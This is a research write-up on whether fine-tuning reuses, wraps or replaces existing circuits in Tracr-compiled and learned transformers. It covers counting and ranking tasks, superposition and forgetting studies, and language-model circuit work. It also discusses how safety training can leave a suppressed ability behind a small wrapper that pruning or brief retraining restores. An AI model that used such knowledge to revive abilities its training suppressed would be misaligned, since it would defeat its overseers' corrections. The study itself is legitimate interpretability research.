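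The result at 0.0001 is the clearest case of reuse in the study, and it matches the forecast from the source code. The model gave the original answer less than 1% of the time, so its behaviour had changed almost completely, but most of its mechanism stayed the same.

The result also held under fully correlated training, where the new letter was always a fixed distance from the old one and a wrapper would have been enough. The model still scored 88.6% on uncorrelated test strings, close to its 90.2% on correlated ones, so it must have learned to find the new rank.

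The counter did the opposite when fine-tuned with the same learning rate and optimiser on fully correlated data. It scored 98.3% on correlated strings and 0.2% on the others. So whether fine-tuning produces a wrapper depends on the program as well as the data and the learning rate.

The layout of the two models may explain the results. In the ranking model, the rank is selected in the second MLP, after the sorting, and the change needs only a few entries in one table, whereas a wrapper would have to learn a separate shift for each letter of the alphabet. In the counter, the letter is selected at the start, and changing one weight in the counting head may be enough to add one. In each model, training at 0.0001 seems to have found the smaller change, which was also closer to the output.

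This result is still partly puzzling because the last head has to move its attention to read a new letter, and saturated attention should make that very hard at such a low learning rate. The counter's head didn't learn to attend to b's even at 0.001, a rate ten times higher.

### What the 99.3% implies

Jain and colleagues write that the distorted sorting led to poor performance on the new task. That explanation fits the middle rates, where the model scored 52.6% and 28.5%, but not the highest rate, where it reached 99.3% even though its attention maps showed the same kind of damage.

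The most likely explanation is that training can succeed in two ways. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the updates were small enough to preserve the sorting, and the model needed only a new readout. At 0.1, training broke the sorting but built something else in its place within 10,000 steps. At 0.01 and 0.001, it broke the sorting but didn't finish building a replacement. If so, the 99.3% result came from replacing the sorting. One way to test this would be to train for longer at 0.01, recording the sorting pattern throughout, and see whether accuracy climbs.

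The model trained at 0.1 did not learn a general method for ranking letters. Its accuracy fell from 99.3% on uncorrelated strings to 34.5% on correlated ones. The correct rule is the same for both, so a model that ranked the letters should do about equally well on each. The model trained at 0.0001, which kept the sort, scored 91.1% and 82.6%. The usual test set alone would make the model with the damaged sort look better, even though it does far worse on strings unlike its training data.

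At 0.01, the model scored 52.6% on uncorrelated strings and only 0.2% on correlated ones. The example strings have nine or ten letters, so picking one at random would be right about 10% of the time. A score of 0.2% means that the model systematically avoided the correct letter. There are at least two possible reasons:

- The training data contained no string in which the new letter was that fixed distance from the old one. The model may have learned to rule out the letter at that distance, which would mean that it still computed something about the old answer.
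- The model may have ranked the letters only roughly, and confused the old and new letters when they were close together in the alphabet. It gave the original answer for 29.7% of the correlated strings, compared with 16.3% of the uncorrelated ones, which supports this explanation.

More varied data removed most of the weakness at 0.1. When 20% of the training strings had the correlation, the model scored 92.0% on correlated strings and 97.1% on uncorrelated ones. When 80% had it, the scores were 99.4% and 98.6%, better than those of the model that kept its sort. So a mechanism learned after the original one breaks down can be just as general if the training data rule out the shortcuts.

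### How far the headline claim holds

The main conclusion of Jain and colleagues is that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a wrapper. They say that their findings are consistent across all their settings. For compiled models, the results are more mixed than that:

| Program and training data | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter, uncorrelated | probably replaced | counts b's, may also still count a's | new task not learned | new task not learned |
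| Counter, fully correlated | shortcut, but pruning finds no wrapper | wrapper | wrapper | probably a wrapper |
| Ranking, uncorrelated | sort damaged, task learned narrowly | sort damaged, task half learned | sort damaged, task not learned | sort reused |
| Ranking, fully correlated | sort damaged, shortcut | sort damaged, partial shortcut | sort damaged, task not learned | sort reused |

For the counter with fully correlated data, the accuracies, attention maps and pruning all support the claim that fine-tuning adds a wrapper, at least at the two middle learning rates. The support is much weaker for the counter with uncorrelated data. At the two lowest rates, the model kept its attention on the a's but didn't learn the new task, and at the highest rate, fine-tuning destroyed the old pattern. Only at 0.01 did the model learn the task and possibly keep the old ability, and the evidence that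 it kept the ability is mostly the attention map.

The ranking model fits the claim only at a learning rate of 0.0001, and even then it learned an edit rather than a wrapper. At the other three learning rates, the original sorting no longer worked.

Jain and colleagues define fine-tuning as training at a much lower rate than the original training, and they call 0.1 "large" and 0.001 "small". They could fairly exclude the counter's result at 0.1 as outside their subject, but not the ranking model's, because its sort was damaged at 0.001. Their definition can't settle which rates count, since a compiled model has no original learning rate. If the only test of a suitable rate is that the old mechanism survives, the claim becomes true by definition.

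All of these runs better fit the narrower claim that fine-tuning tends to find a small change to the existing mechanism when such a change is enough to fit the training data and the steps are small enough not to break the mechanism. Depending on the program, the change may be a wrapper that fails on new kinds of strings or an edit that works on nearly all of them. When no small change is within reach, the model doesn't learn the task at low learning rates, and higher rates can overwrite the existing mechanism.

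This means that safety training may either leave an ability in place or destroy it. The counting model shows that a model can stop giving its old answers even though only a single weight hides them. Fine-tuning can also unintentionally destroy a mechanism that would have been useful for the new task, as it did in the ranking model.

### Later work on compiled weights

These results come from one set of experiments on two short programs, and no later study seems to have fine-tuned a compiled model on a new task. Later work, such as *Tracr-Injection* and Sah's arithmetic circuits, puts compiled programs into pretrained models but addresses other questions.

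Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) report the closest later experiment in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*. They used ALTA, another compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, to build a 42-layer model that decides whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The model reads one position per layer and flips a stored bit at every 1. They wanted to know whether ordinary training would find such a simple solution if the loss also rewarded weights that take few bits to describe.

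Models that started from random weights learned to classify strings of up to 20 digits perfectly, but the one trained with this reward scored only 60.4% on strings of 21 to 40 digits. The model with compiled weights scored 100% on the longer strings. Its weights took about 870 bits to describe, compared with 2.8 million for the randomly started model. The loss therefore strongly favoured the compiled solution, but gradient descent did not reach it from a random start.

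This supports one idea from the ranking model, that the starting weights can determine which mechanism a model ends up with even when the data and the loss are the same. It doesn't test reuse, because the compiled model's task never changed. The paper is also unclear about whether Shaw and colleagues trained the compiled weights further or only measured their performance.

Their preparations would be useful to anyone repeating the fine-tuning experiments on deeper programs. They couldn't train a transformer with 40 or more layers on this task without some form of normalisation, which compiled weights don't normally allow for. So they changed the compiler to work with a tanh function, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. They also encoded each variable with 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, and scaled up the weights to keep the outputs close to those extremes. The scaling made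 the compiled model more robust to noise, but it also puts the tanh function where it is almost flat, so gradients through it would again be very small.

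## Find where the artificial weights distort the verdict

Tracr's weights can distort a fine-tuning study because they are the starting point for training, so they affect which changes gradient descent makes. They also affect how large those changes look when a researcher prunes the model or reads its attention maps. Some of the weights' unnatural properties make the original circuit more likely to survive, while others make it easier to destroy.

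Lindner and colleagues point out several of these properties. They call Tracr inefficient because it reserves separate dimensions for every variable in every layer, whereas real models likely use the same dimensions for several features. They call it unrealistic because it fills in weight matrices by hand and gives each feature its own axis. A better compiler could fix much of this, but they expect compiled models always to be simpler than learned ones, and they warn that results on compiled models may not carry over to learned ones. An interpretability tool that works on compiled models has therefore met only a minimum requirement. A tool could also fail on compiled models but work on real ones, if it relies on something that only real models have.

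These warnings mostly concern tools that examine a fixed model. In a fine-tuning study, the same properties also influence what the model turns into.

### Separate storage protects the old circuit

A compiled model stores different variables in directions at right angles to each other. A trained model probably stores many features in overlapping directions, so training on one feature can disturb another.

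Suppose a layer can hold two features, A and B, with directions a and b of length 1. A later part of the model reads the layer's activity x through a list of weights w and gets w·x. If a training example contains only feature B and the reading is too low, gradient descent adds a multiple s of B's direction to the weights:

new w = w + s · b

The reading for B rises by s · (b·b), which is s. The reading for A changes by s · (a·b), which is s times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. For a step of s = 0.5:

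| | At right angles | Cosine of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of B | (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.954) |
| Change in the reading for B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change in the reading for A | 0 | 0.15 |

In the second case, the reading for A moves by 0.3 of the step even though A was absent from the training example. If the model rounds this reading to a whole number, its old answers stay correct until the reading for B has moved by about 1.7. When training changes the readings for many features, these changes partly cancel in their effect on A. For example, 25 equal steps along different features, each with a cosine to A of 0.3 or −0.3 at random, would typically move the reading for A by 1.5 steps (0.3 × √25).

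Fine-tuning data for a new task usually contain nothing that would correct this drift, so the old circuit in a trained model could degrade even if the new task doesn't require it to change. In a compiled model, the variables can't interfere with each other in this way at the start of training, so the original circuit probably survives more often than it would in a trained model.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived a similar result for knowledge editing, which changes single facts in a language model by calculating new weights directly. After a series of edits, the error in the stored value of some unrelated fact j is

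error_j = Σ_i p_ij · d_i

Here d_i is the change that edit i makes to its own fact, and p_ij measures how much the model's representations of facts i and j overlap after a rescaling that gives all directions equal variance. If they don't overlap, p_ij is zero and edit i doesn't change fact j.

Hu and colleagues found overlap between facts in every layer of every model they examined, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. But most pairs were nearly orthogonal, and larger models came closer to full separation. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore probably high for two unrelated features.

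Related features may overlap more. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) also predicts that changing one overlapping feature disturbs others, and it separates incidental overlap from overlap that reflects a real relationship in the data. In a model that had learned to count several letters, the counts of a's and b's might well overlap because they are related. Interference would then be strongest between similar tasks, such as those Jain and colleagues chose. But the shared directions might also make it easier for the new task to use the old circuit, so it's hard to predict whether the overlap would cause more damage or more reuse.

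### Experiments on overlap and forgetting

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to features when a network learns several tasks in sequence. It distinguishes two kinds of damage. In the first, a feature changes direction or strength so that later parts of the network no longer read it correctly, but a new readout can fix this. In the second, the feature loses "allocated capacity", a measure of how cleanly the layer stores it, and no later layer can restore that. A newly trained probe could still find the old count after the first kind of damage, but severe damage of the second kind would look like replacement.

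For a feature with vector a, the capacity is

C = (a·a)² / Σ_f (a·f)²

where the sum runs over the vectors f of all the features in the layer, including a itself. Two features of length 1 with a cosine of 0.3 each have a capacity of 0.92. If one of them fades to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.74. If the two are at right angles, fading to half leaves the capacity at 1, so separate storage protects against fading as well as interference.

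Masip and colleagues tested this in small networks that learned five tasks in turn. When each task used its own features and left the others inactive, the old features got no gradient from the new task. The networks forgot most when every feature was active in every task but only some helped with the current task. The unhelpful features faded and overlapped more. Adding layers made this much worse and caused some forgetting even when the tasks shared no features.

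The compiled counter seems closer to the harmful case. Its fine-tuning strings still contain a's, so the count of a's stays active, but on uncorrelated data it helps little in predicting the new answer. Storing the old count separately protects it from training on other features, but not from training that acts on the count itself.

Overlap doesn't always lead to forgetting, either. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained networks to represent 50 artificial features in as few as five dimensions, and tracked each feature's strength and its overlap with the others. Weak features with a lot of overlap faded fastest, while strong ones held up fairly well despite heavy overlap.

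The main circuit of a well-trained model probably relies on strong features, so it may be sturdier than the two-feature example suggests. But Wasilewski and colleagues mixed old examples into the training, which ordinary fine-tuning often doesn't do. They also measured how strongly each feature was represented, which doesn't show directly whether the network could still do the old task.

In a more realistic test, Masip and colleagues trained an image classifier on five pairs of classes, one pair at a time. Its accuracy on earlier pairs fell, although the overlap between its most important features stayed fairly stable. They then built a new output layer from the features' current directions, which should have restored the accuracy if misreading were the only problem. The new layer clearly helped only on the first pair, so they concluded that fading was the main cause. They consider this result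 preliminary. When the model had to tell all the classes apart, the features overlapped more.

These studies measured overlap in language models and forgetting in small networks. No published study seems to have fine-tuned the same known circuit both with separate storage and with overlapping storage, so the effect of storage on verdicts about reuse is still a prediction.

### One feature per axis makes a wrapper look smaller

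Tracr also lines up each feature with a single dimension of the residual stream. This alignment shouldn't affect what the model learns under plain gradient descent. If a researcher rotated the residual stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would give the same outputs, and every training step would be the rotated version of the original step. This also holds for the SGD with momentum that Jain and colleagues used, but not for Adam.

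Alignment does matter for pruning. In the counter trained on correlated data, deleting a single weight brought back much of the old behaviour. Suppose training had made this wrapper by adding 0.5 to one weight linking one dimension of a 100-dimensional residual stream to a head's key. A random rotation would spread the same change over 100 weights, at about 0.05 each. Deleting any one of them would have little effect, even though the rotated model would give the same answer as the original on every string.

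The result shows that the wrapper was simple, but whether it fits in one weight depends on the choice of axes. Lindner and colleagues mention rotation as an easy way to make a compiled model harder to read. Repeating the pruning test on a rotated copy would show how much of the result comes from the wrapper's alignment with the axes.

### Mostly zero weights make training easy to undo

Pruning sets a weight to zero, and most weights in a compiled model start at or near zero, so pruning a weight that has changed usually restores its original value almost exactly. If training moves a weight from 0 to 0.5, pruning undoes the change. In a trained model, the same wrapper might move a weight from 0.4 to 0.9. Pruning that weight would leave it 0.4 below its original value and could damage the old circuit.

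So even if fine-tuning a trained model produced an equally simple wrapper, pruning might not reveal it. A fairer test for both kinds of model is to reset the weight to its value before fine-tuning, which researchers can do if they have kept the base model.

The zeros also affect training. They keep gradients from reaching idle parts and leave few weights serving more than one purpose. Training can then adjust one weight with few side effects, which favours small, clean wrappers.

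Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, measured how different Tracr's weights are from those that training produces. They compared compiled models with ordinary models trained on the same tasks, and with models they had trained to follow the compiled circuits. They used two measures:

- The KL divergence between histograms of the weights. This is zero if two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. They report it for one task, finding the fraction of letters so far that are "x".
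- The correlation between the models' accuracies when they lose parts. An automatic search rejected parts that seemed unimportant, with a stricter or looser threshold each time. The researchers replaced the activity of the rejected parts with its average and recorded the accuracy. The figures are averages over five tasks.

| Compared with an ordinary trained model | KL divergence of weights | Correlation under ablation |
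|---|---|---|
| Tracr model | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Model trained to follow the compiled circuit, strict method | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Model trained to follow the compiled circuit, looser method | 0.12 | 0.86 |

In a separate comparison on 11 tasks, the strictly trained models also behaved more like ordinary ones than the Tracr models did.

The histograms show that Tracr's weights are unusual, but not where each weight is. Shuffling all the weights in a trained model would ruin it without changing its histogram. The correlations are more relevant to fine-tuning because they compare how models respond to damage, but the researchers caused that damage by removing whole parts, while fine-tuning makes many small changes to the weights. Neither measure shows how much more often a circuit would survive fine-tuning in a Tracr model.

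### Exact tables without backups make the circuit fragile

Tracr's lookup tables are built for precise inputs, and the model has only one copy of each table. This makes the original circuit easier to destroy, so it biases the verdict in the opposite direction from separate storage.

High counts are the most fragile. On a string with ten a's, if fine-tuning shrinks the counting head's output by just 5%, the model will probably return eleven. The feature is only slightly weaker and has kept its full capacity, but the table maps it to the wrong count.

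Backup copies would make such damage less serious. If training broke each copy half of the time, independently of the others, at least one of three copies would survive 87.5% of the time. Real copies are unlikely to fail independently, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

There is some evidence that trained models have backups. Gupta and colleagues examined a circuit in GPT-2, found by other researchers, that chooses the right name to complete a sentence. They replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity on another sentence. This changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average for parts in the circuit and 0.9% for parts outside it. By contrast, in 11 of their 16 main models trained to follow Tracr circuits, replacing any part of the circuit changed nearly every answer.

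Gupta and colleagues suggest that the GPT-2 circuit may be more spread out or more redundant. But researchers found the circuit by searching, so it might also be wrong or incomplete. The analysis left out the first MLP, which changed the answer 99.9% of the time but which the original study had not examined. The small XOR networks and the pretrained models that Yavuz studied give independent evidence of redundancy.

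Redundancy would also complicate the verdict, because fine-tuning could destroy one copy of a circuit and leave another running. An interchange intervention on one copy might then have little effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model had stopped using the old count.

Fragility may partly explain why the ranking model lost its sort at a learning rate as low as 0.001. A trained model might have kept a rough version of the sort after the same amount of change. Nobody has tested this, but a researcher could do so by adding a second copy of the sorting circuit to the compiled model and repeating the run.

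### Little spare width discourages a second circuit

Because Tracr fits a model's width to its program, there are few spare parts for a new circuit beside the old one.

The residual stream is probably not the tightest constraint. In the model for finding the fraction of x's, it has 14 dimensions, but Lindner and colleagues compressed them to six with almost no loss of accuracy. Training could also reuse the dimensions that hold variables later layers no longer need.

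Attention heads are scarcer, since the counting and ranking models have only one idle head each. In the ranking model, a second sort could use the idle head, but to copy its answer to index 1, it would have to share the last head with the old circuit.

We should therefore expect compiled models to form fewer second circuits than trained models of ordinary size. Fine-tuning would instead produce wrappers or edits in some cases and replacements in others, so this property could make survival look more or less common. Gupta and colleagues gave their models up to four heads per layer, rather than the one or two usual in Tracr models, so that some heads could stay outside the circuit. They didn't test whether fine-tuning would use those heads for a new task.

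### A single task creates conflict and removes alternatives

A compiled counter has only one task, and its input doesn't specify which letter to count. When Jain and colleagues trained it to count b's instead of a's, the correct answer for "a b b" changed from 1 to 2. The old answer became wrong on nearly every fine-tuning example, so training directly penalized it.

A compiled model fine-tuned from counting a's to counting b's can't keep both behaviours, because the same input would need two different outputs. The models that learned to count from examples avoided this conflict because each string began with tokens specifying the task. Such a model can in principle keep counting a's when the tokens call for it and count b's the rest of the time. Results from compiled models may therefore overstate how readily fine-tuning suppresses an old ability or damages the circuit behind it.

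The compiled counter's only working circuit counts a's, so fine-tuning has to adapt that circuit or build another one. A large language model may already contain a circuit that is useful for the new task, and a small change could be enough to make the model use it. We therefore can't use compiled models to measure how often fine-tuning selects an existing ability.

A third effect makes old features more likely to survive in compiled models. In their toy networks, Masip and colleagues found that old features lost more capacity when the new task trained more readouts of the same layer. In a layer of m dimensions, p independent readouts leave only m − p dimensions in which a feature can stay at right angles to all of them. Usually only one or two later operations use a variable in a compiled model, while many more may use a feature in a language model.

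This limitation also applies to the more natural models that Gupta and colleagues trained, since each has only one circuit. They note that these models have too few features to show superposition. The models' weights look much more realistic, but we can't use them to answer the question about overlapping storage.

### The findings most exposed to distortion

The properties affect different findings about compiled models:

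| Finding | Properties that could exaggerate it | Evidence for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The old count survives beneath a wrapper | separate storage | overlap caused errors in calculations for edited language models, but nobody has compared fine-tuned circuits |
| A single weight hides the old count | aligned features, zero weights | follows from the arithmetic of rotation and pruning, but untested |
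| Fine-tuning destroys the sort | exact tables, no backups, one task | GPT-2 may have backups, but their effect on fine-tuning is only a prediction |
| Second circuits are rare | few attention heads, idle parts that barely learn | only a prediction |

We can't add these effects up to get a corrected verdict, because no one has measured their sizes. Their balance probably also depends on the learning rate. A fragile circuit may tolerate small steps and benefit from separate storage, but large steps may break it before they would break a trained model's circuit.

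A finding is more convincing when the artificial weights should have made it less likely. The best candidate is the counter trained on uncorrelated data at a learning rate of 0.01, which learned to count b's and may have kept its count of a's, although the evidence for that is weak. Its few attention heads should have made it hard to keep both counts, so a trained model with more capacity might do this more easily.

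By contrast, aligned features and zero weights both make a single-weight wrapper more likely, so it is a poor guide to how easily someone could remove a wrapper from a trained model.

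## Check the verdict against models that learned their task

Jain and colleagues repeated the counting experiment on transformers that had learned to count from examples. If fine-tuning changes these models in the same way, the results from compiled models are less likely to be a side effect of Tracr's unusual weights. Other researchers have looked for the same changes in ordinary language models, where they first had to search for the circuit.

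### A counter trained on strings from a grammar

The training strings came from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing symbols in which chance decides between rules that apply to the same symbol. Suppose S can become "X Y" or "Y X", X can become "a b" or "c", and Y can become "b b" or "a c". Starting from S, one possible series of replacements is "X Y", "a b Y" and "a b a c". The result has more structure than a random string, a little like the syntax of a language. Jain and colleagues used a larger grammar and took a 250-letter stretch from each string it produced.

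The trained model is a transformer with about 3 million parameters and six blocks, each with six attention heads. Each input begins with tokens that specify the task. For example, "count", "a" and "40" mean that the model should count the a's among the last 40 letters. The model learned five kinds of task at once, including finding the sixth occurrence of a letter.

Before fine-tuning, the models differed in the share of their counting examples that asked for b's. The model with a share of 0.001 counted b's correctly only 27.1% of the time, while those with a share of 0.1 or 0.3 were right 99.9% of the time, so counting b's wasn't a new task for them. The model that rarely had to count b's is therefore the fairest comparison for the compiled counter.

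They then trained each model for 10,000 steps to count only b's. In correlated strings, there was always one more b than a.

### The shortcut appears again

This table shows how often the model with a share of 0.001 counted b's correctly in uncorrelated test strings after fine-tuning. Each column is a learning rate.

| Share of training strings with the correlation | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
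|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.8% | 51.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 98.1% | 23.7% |
| 0.8 | 99.8% | 85.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

The pattern is very similar to the compiled counter's. After training on fully correlated data, the model scored at least 99.9% on correlated strings and almost zero on the others. Including some counterexamples in the training data prevented this gap at high learning rates but not at the lowest one. When 80% of the strings had the correlation, the model trained at a learning rate of 0.000001 still scored 99.7% on correlated strings and only 8.9% on the rest.

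More surprisingly, models that could already count b's also fell into the shortcut. These are accuracies on uncorrelated strings at a learning rate of 0.00001:

| Share of b's in the original counting examples | Counting b's before fine-tuning | Counting b's after uncorrelated training | Counting b's after fully correlated training | Counting a's after uncorrelated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
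| 0.001 | 27.1% | 99.8% | 0% | 10.2% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 3.6% | 85.3% |
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 100% | 19.6% | 97.5% |

A model that starts with the right ability may not keep using it after fine-tuning. The model with a share of 0.1 started with a correct method for counting b's and ended up almost unable to use it. One reason may be that the method was less reliable on the artificial, correlated strings. After very gentle training on uncorrelated data, the model scored only 84.6% on the correlated strings, so the number of a's could still help it reduce the loss.

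The last column shows that the model with a share of 0.3 learned to count b's and still counted a's when asked, which the compiled counter couldn't do without task tokens.

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) also finds that the original training mix matters. It describes small models that learned two copying tasks, with a label in the input indicating which one to do, and were then fine-tuned to refuse one. The more the two tasks relied on the same circuitry, the more the models also refused the task they were still supposed to do.

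### Does the old count survive?

The model with a share of 0.001 may still compute the number of a's, even though it seems to lose its original ability. It may have learned to output the number of b's whichever letter the input asks for. After training on uncorrelated data at a rate of 0.0001, when asked for a's, it was correct on 9.5% of uncorrelated strings and 0% of correlated ones. These are roughly the scores we'd expect if it always output the number of b's. Correlated strings always have one more b than a, so that output would always be wrong. In uncorrelated strings, the two counts are equal about 8% of the time, assuming 40 letters drawn evenly from a, b and c.

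Another experiment by Jain and colleagues shows that this can happen. They trained a model with three tokens that all meant "count", using one with every letter and the other two only with "a". They then fine-tuned the model to count b's using the first token. Afterwards it failed to count a's with that token, but it still counted them perfectly with either of the other two, provided that b's had been common enough in the original training.

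They also used pruning, probes and retraining to look for the old count directly. After correlated fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's in the model with a share of 0.001, but made it less accurate at counting b's. A "neuron" here is a whole row of a weight matrix, with at least 192 weights in this model, so the smallest deletion removed at least 960 weights, still a tiny part of the model. The recovery is more impressive than it would be in a compiled model, because setting a trained weight to zero doesn't return it to its original value.

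For uncorrelated data, the pruning results again depended on the learning rate. At learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00001, pruning found a wrapper only if the training data contained correlated strings. At 0.000001, it found one even without them, but the model trained at that rate had only half learned to count b's.

In most cases, linear probes could read the number of a's from the fine-tuned models about as well as from the original. The exception in the main comparison was the model trained at a learning rate of 0.00001 with the correlation in a 0.001 share of its training strings. The probes worked better when more of the strings had the correlation. The exception matters because this model had learned a task that was new to it. At the lower learning rate, the old count stayed easy to read, but the model didn't fully learn to count b's.

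However, Jain and colleagues didn't run the same probes on a model that had never learned to count a's, so some of this accuracy may not depend on the old circuit.

### How quickly the count returned

Retraining on a's restored the ability within 100 to 1,000 steps in the models that had often counted b's in their original training, where Jain and colleagues call the old ability strongly relevant. With a share of 0.001, where they call it weakly relevant, recovery took about 3,000 steps. The baseline, a model that had first learned to count b's from scratch, needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

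The weakly relevant case matches the compiled counter more closely, and there the head start was only about a third. Some of that head start may also have come from the fine-tuned model having already learned what the token "a" means in a request, while the baseline seems to have been trained only on requests for b's.

Fast learning can also come from parts of a model that the old circuit barely uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes small networks that learned addition and were then fine-tuned on another operation. Networks with a concentrated circuit took 640 passes through the data, those with a distributed circuit took 1,540, and new networks took 1,410. Much of the concentrated networks' advantage came from nearly unused neurons. So relearning speed depends on how the original training spread the computation across the network, as well as on whether the old circuit survives.

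Jain and colleagues also ran a harder version of the test, in which they trained models to answer requests for a's with the number of b's. This makes the old answer wrong in the same way as in the compiled counter. These models relearned to count a's about as quickly as the others, and faster than the baselines. Probes could still recover the old count in most cases. This is fairly good evidence that directly penalizing an answer doesn't necessarily remove the computation behind it.

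### Compared with the compiled counter

The table compares the compiled counter with the learned model that had rarely counted b's.

| Test | Compiled counter | Learned counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correlated data | shortcut at every rate | shortcut at every rate |
| Half the strings correlated | counts b's at higher rates, shortcut at lower ones | counts b's at the two higher rates, mostly a shortcut at the lowest |
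| Deletion that restores counting of a's after correlated training | one weight | 5 to 15 neurons |
| Uncorrelated data, at rates high enough to learn the task | pruning finds no wrapper | pruning finds no wrapper, and the old count is harder to read |
| Relearning to count a's | faster than the baseline | somewhat faster than the baseline |

Both models support the claim that fine-tuning on correlated data adds a small wrapper over an old ability, so the compiled result isn't just an artefact of Tracr's weights. They give much weaker support to the claim that the old ability survives when the model properly learns a new task.

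The main difference between the compiled and learned models is the size of the wrapper. Pruning a single weight was enough to remove it from the compiled model, which fits the prediction that weights that are mostly zero and features that are aligned make wrappers look smaller. But the comparison is unfair, because Jain and colleagues usually pruned individual weights in compiled models and whole neurons in learned ones. When they also pruned neurons in the compiled counter, a few were again enough.

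The learned model also retained its abilities more flexibly, but this could be due to its task tokens, size or training. It is much larger than the compiled model, and Jain and colleagues trained the two with different optimisers, so the learning rates aren't directly comparable. A better comparison would use a learned model with the same shape, input format and optimiser as the compiled one.

There is also no learned version of the ranking program. The second task Jain and colleagues studied in learned models was finding the position of a letter's sixth occurrence, and its results broadly match those for counting. The clearest damage in the compiled experiments was to the ranking model's sort, and nobody has checked whether a sort learned from data would break as easily.

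### Story models trained to avoid twists

For a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues trained language models with 91 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompts listed features the story should have, such as a plot twist or a bad ending. The researchers then tried three ways of training the models not to write twists. The first removed all stories with twists from the data. The other two did this and also attached the "twist" label to other stories, either ones that had another feature or random ones without a twist.

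Simply removing the stories didn't work very well. Depending on the learning rate, 44% or 69% of the stories that these models wrote on request still had a twist, according to a classifier that was right 92% of the time. Attaching the label to random stories lowered this to 12%, the same as for a control model trained without any twists. This makes it the cleanest case for comparing how quickly the models learned to write twists again:

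| Steps of retraining | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned at the higher rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned at the lower rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models learned faster at first. The control later caught up, but never on the loss, which is a more sensitive measure.

Probes for whether a story contained a twist were only slightly less accurate after fine-tuning, and were still much more accurate than probes on the control model. The counting experiment lacked this comparison. However, the probes show only that the models could still recognise a twist in a finished story, not that they could write one.

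### Language models that kept their circuits

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models reuse Llama-7B's circuit for tracking objects by running that circuit, unchanged, in those models. Given a list such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q" followed by "Box F contains the", the model should answer "apple".

They found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that could do this as well as the whole model. They then replaced the output of every other head with its average and measured the accuracy in each model:

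| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | The 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

The old heads alone reached 88% or more of each model's accuracy, while random sets of heads scored close to zero. But Llama-7B already had much of this accuracy. Goat-7B improved by 16 percentage points, and the old heads account for only 7 of them, or 44% of the improvement, compared with 38% for FLoat-7B. When the researchers searched these two models again, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained almost all of the old circuit. The added heads did the same jobs as the original ones, so the method stayed the same even though the circuit more than doubled.

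The fine-tuning data didn't include the box task, so this experiment shows what arithmetic training did to an existing skill but provides less evidence about how a model learns a new one.

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 directly on the task they measured. The correct continuation of "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" is "Rebecca". They judged reuse by what each head did. The original heads became stronger, and the heads that joined the circuit duplicated roles already in it. After 100 passes through the data, the new circuit scored 26.65 for favouring the right name over the wrong one. The original circuit, run in the same fine-tuned model, scored within 0.41 of that.

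They also trained the model on wrong answers, such as a random name. This mainly damaged heads that were already in the circuit, including those that copy the right name to the output. A few passes through correct data restored the original mechanism, much like reverse fine-tuning. But GPT-2 could do this task well from the start, so there was little reason for training on correct examples to build anything new.

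### Studies that found new circuits

Wang and colleagues chose tasks with more to learn. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, their model's accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.2% when they trained all of its weights. To measure change in the circuit, they counted the parts or connections that entered or left it between consecutive saved versions of the model, averaged these counts, and divided by the size of the initial circuit.

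This measure can overstate the lasting change. A connection that drops out of the circuit and then returns counts twice, although the final circuit is the same. The circuit includes only the 5% of connections with the highest scores, so small changes in score near the cut-off can move connections in or out. Since the base model got most answers wrong, its "original circuit" wasn't a working method for the task, so a change in it doesn't contradict evidence that fine-tuning preserves abilities that already work.

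*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) studies models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. It counts a head as new if the head appears in the fine-tuned model's circuit but not in the base model's. After the models had learned from a stronger model's reasoning, their circuits still contained about two thirds of the old heads, along with many new ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, added fewer heads, and many of these disappeared later in training.

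There are two reasons to doubt that the new heads are new mechanisms. First, the researchers searched each model for circuits using text in that model's own style, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" for the reasoning model, so the circuits may differ partly because the models were producing different text. Second, switching the new heads off had inconsistent effects. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 30.0% to 26.6% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a difference of one problem out of 30, but rose from 40.0% to 53.3% in a model with 7 billion parameters.

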